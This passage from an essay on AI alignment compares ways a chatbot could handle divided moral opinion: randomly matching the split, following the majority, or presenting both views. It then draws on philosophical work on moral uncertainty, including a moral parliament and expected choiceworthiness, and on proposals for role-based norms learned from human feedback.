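Matching represents a population's views fairly, but it can give different answers to users who ask about the same situation. Suppose the daughter has a sister, and each separately asks the first chatbot about their mother. They will get opposite advice 2 × 0.55 × 0.45 = 49.5% of the time, and nothing about the sisters or their mother explains the difference. People would object to a judge who chose each sentence at random from those other judges had given in similar cases, even if the proportions were right.

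A user can also ask again until the chatbot gives the answer they want. Someone hoping for permission to lie would get it within three tries 91% of the time. Two human friends might also give the sisters opposite advice, but each could explain their view and would probably repeat it the next day.

A chatbot that always gives the majority view treats the sisters alike, but it gives the 55% all the influence and the 45% none. If opinion moves from 51–49 to 49–51, the advice to everyone reverses. When millions of people consult the same chatbot, the advice may also enlarge the majority it was based on. Close divisions are common. *Demographic Pluralism* (2026) found that no answer had more than 60% support in 56.8% of the question-country pairs in GlobalOpinionQA, a collection of survey questions asked in many countries. In each of those cases, a model that gave only the most popular answer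 would leave out the views of at least 40% of people.

A reply that presents both views avoids these problems, though the daughter may want a recommendation. The chatbot could ask how her mother reacts to the news and what she used to say about honesty, then base its advice on the answers. Two users might still get different advice, but only because their situations differ.

Presenting both views works for advice but fails for many actions. A program that moderates a website has to either delete a post or leave it up. Matching the split in human opinion would mean deleting one of two identical posts and leaving the other. In such cases the developer needs a single rule and a fair way to choose it.

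### Acting without knowing which moral theory is right

Philosophers have studied a similar problem for one person who is unsure which moral theory is true. Newberry and Ord (2021), in *The Parliamentary Approach to Moral Uncertainty*, give the example of Kira, who is choosing dinner. She would enjoy the pork pie most, then linguine with clams, then lentil curry. Her confidence is split among four theories, and on the first three an option is permissible only if it produces the most welfare that counts:

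| | Only human welfare counts (40%) | Pigs count too, but clams don't (30%) | All animals count (10%) | Eating pork is always wrong (20%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pork pie | Permissible | Wrong | Wrong | Wrong |
| Linguine with clams | Wrong | Permissible | Wrong | Permissible |
| Lentil curry | Wrong | Wrong | Permissible | Permissible |

One rule is to follow the theory one is most confident in. Kira then orders the pork pie, although she is 60% sure that this is wrong. The rule resembles mode-seeking because it keeps the highest peak and ignores the rest. Its result also depends on how one divides the theories. Newberry and Ord imagine someone who is 90% confident in utilitarianism, split equally among ten versions, and 10% confident in egoism. Egoism is then the favorite theory, at 10% against 9% for each version of utilitarianism, even if all ten versions forbid what egoism requires.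 A language model has the same problem when it splits the probability of one meaning among synonyms.

The counterpart of mode-covering would be to pick a theory at random, with probability equal to one's confidence in it, so that Kira eats the pork pie 40% of the time. In *Moral Uncertainty, Proportionality and Bargaining*, Kaczmarek, Lloyd and Plant discuss something similar for decisions that can be divided, such as splitting donations among charities in proportion to one's confidence in the theories that recommend them. They say that philanthropists distribute billions of dollars in roughly this way, although no earlier account of moral uncertainty supports it. Splitting donations differs from choosing advice at random because every charity gets a share of the money, while the user gets only one view.

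A third rule is to maximize expected choiceworthiness, which *Moral Uncertainty* (MacAskill, Bykvist and Ord, 2020) examines at book length. It weighs how good or bad an option is on each theory by one's confidence in that theory. Suppose each step down in Kira's enjoyment lowers an option's value by one unit on the first three theories, harming clams lowers it by ten on the third, and eating pork lowers it by at least ten on each theory that forbids it. The expected loss is then 0.8 × 1 + 0.1 × 10 = 1.8 for the linguine, 0.8 × 2 = 1.6 for the curry and at least 6 for the pork pie, so Kira orders the curry. If harming clams lowered the value by only five units, she would order the linguine, with an expected loss of 1.3.

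Like reward training, this ends in a single best option. But a theory in which Kira has 10% confidence decides the outcome, because so much is at stake according to it. Neither direction of the KL divergence includes the stakes, and neither do ordinary comparisons, as the Pell Grant case showed. Including them creates other difficulties. There is no generally accepted way to compare a unit of wrongness on one theory with a unit on another. And if someone gives even a tiny probability to the theory that killing an insect is as bad as killing a person, that theory may govern most of what they do. Similarly, rare answers with enormous scores can dominate reward training.

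Newberry and Ord prefer a moral parliament. Each theory has delegates in proportion to one's confidence in it, so Kira's parliament of 100 has 40, 30, 10 and 20. The delegates bargain believing that each option's chance of winning equals its share of the votes, so even a large party has a reason to make concessions to a small one. In fact, the option with the most votes wins. Newberry and Ord expect Kira's parliament to choose the curry, because few delegates like it best but none strongly object.

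Suppose two theories have equal numbers of delegates. The first rates option A at 100 and B at 0, the second rates them the other way round, and both rate a compromise C at 60. Without a deal, each side expects 50 from the lottery, so both gain by voting for C. Maximizing expected choiceworthiness also selects C if the two scales count equally, but selects B if a point on the second scale is worth two on the first. The parliament works without comparing the scales. Its weakness is that separate votes can contradict one another, with X beating Y, Y beating Z and Z beating X.

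The parliament's delegates choose a middle option only if enough of them can accept it, whereas the even model in the five-point survey put probability on the middle regardless of what people wanted. The parliament is therefore not mode-covering in the same way, although every theory is represented and the result can lie between the peaks.

The analogy fails because confidence in a theory is different from the share of people who hold it. If 30% of a country thinks eating meat is wrong, nobody has to be 30% confident that it is. People also have claims that theories lack, so misleading citizens about an election wrongs them, while misleading imaginary delegates about the voting rule wrongs nobody. Gabriel adds that someone who has used a moral parliament still has to justify the result to others who reasonably divide their confidence differently. *Normative Moral Pluralism for AI* (2025)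 treats the numbers as the weight each moral consideration should have in a decision, rather than as headcounts or degrees of belief, but someone still has to set the weights.

### Norms for a role

Gabriel argues that "AI cannot be made ethical just by learning from people's existing choices," and that learning what people approve of isn't enough either, because they could be mistaken in both. People sometimes choose what harms them, and some want to harm or control others. People who have had few opportunities may also have learned to want less than they deserve. Even choosing the data requires moral judgment, such as deciding whether to include the behavior of people who are plainly unethical.

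His alternative is to align AI with principles that people can accept as fair despite their different beliefs. He considers three ways to find them. The first is to look for principles that people already share for different reasons, such as human rights. The second is to ask what people would choose if they didn't know their own beliefs or place in society, an idea from the philosopher John Rawls. The third is to combine people's views through voting and public discussion. In each case, a principle's authority comes from how people reached it, and how often a view appears in text doesn't show that.

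*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) proposes norms for particular roles. A self-driving car should follow the rules of the road, and a chatbot should meet the standards of a good assistant, which the people affected should negotiate. The paper argues that training on human feedback already works somewhat like this. Annotators usually judge whether an answer is helpful, harmless or truthful, and the answer they choose may differ from the one they would enjoy as users. On this view, the proper target is the standard that their choices give evidence about.

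Pooling users' preferences can give a different result from following a norm. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues imagine asking users whether they would enjoy a model that can generate copyrighted stories. Most say yes, so pooling their preferences favors building it. A norm might instead give copyright holders a veto. For judgments of harm, they suggest giving more weight to the people it would affect most, since a majority may not notice some forms of discrimination.

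On their account, a good assistant recognizes that some choices are hard, doesn't pretend to know which option is better, and helps the person decide. That supports giving the daughter both views and asking about her mother. But that response isn't neutral, because someone who thinks lying to the mother is plainly wrong will object to an assistant that presents it as a reasonable choice.

People may not agree on norms either. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues reply that developers could use norms that people would agree on if they negotiated, and that people can use separate systems when the effects on others are small. Where the effects are large, they hope people will at least agree on minimal safety standards. They also expect people to agree on norms more easily than on how to rank every outcome. This is plausible for the rules of the road but less so for the dementia case, because the mother is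 the person most affected and may no longer be able to negotiate.

### Learning the norms from people

Developers who move from preferences to norms still need human evidence. They have to use what people write, say and choose to find out which norms people accept, what those norms mean and how they apply. "Be honest" and "be kind" are both sensible norms for an assistant, but they conflict in the daughter's case. *Principles Do Not Apply Themselves* (Razeghi, 2026) argues that general principles rarely determine how they should be applied, and cites findings that in a substantial part of preference data, the principles conflict or don't favor either answer.

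Suppose developers ask 100 people whether a reply to the daughter meets the agreed standard of honesty, and 70 say yes. The other 30 may have misread the reply or have a stricter idea of honesty. The developers again have to decide whether to match, pool, judge or overrule these answers. If they fit a reward model to the answers, they return to likelihood training on human choices.

The proposal does change the question developers ask and whose answers they count. A person who would enjoy copyrighted stories may still say that an assistant shouldn't produce them, so asking about the assistant's role can give better evidence than asking about enjoyment. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues accept that preferences are still evidence of the values behind them. Gabriel likewise says that in practice developers can align AI only with beliefs about value.

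Both objectives can use this evidence. Likelihood training can teach a model how people use words such as "honest" and "harm" and what reasons they give, and reward training can favor replies that meet the agreed standard. Neither objective tests whether the agreement was fair, so the model could fit the judgments just as well if the developers had consulted only their own staff about what the daughter should hear.
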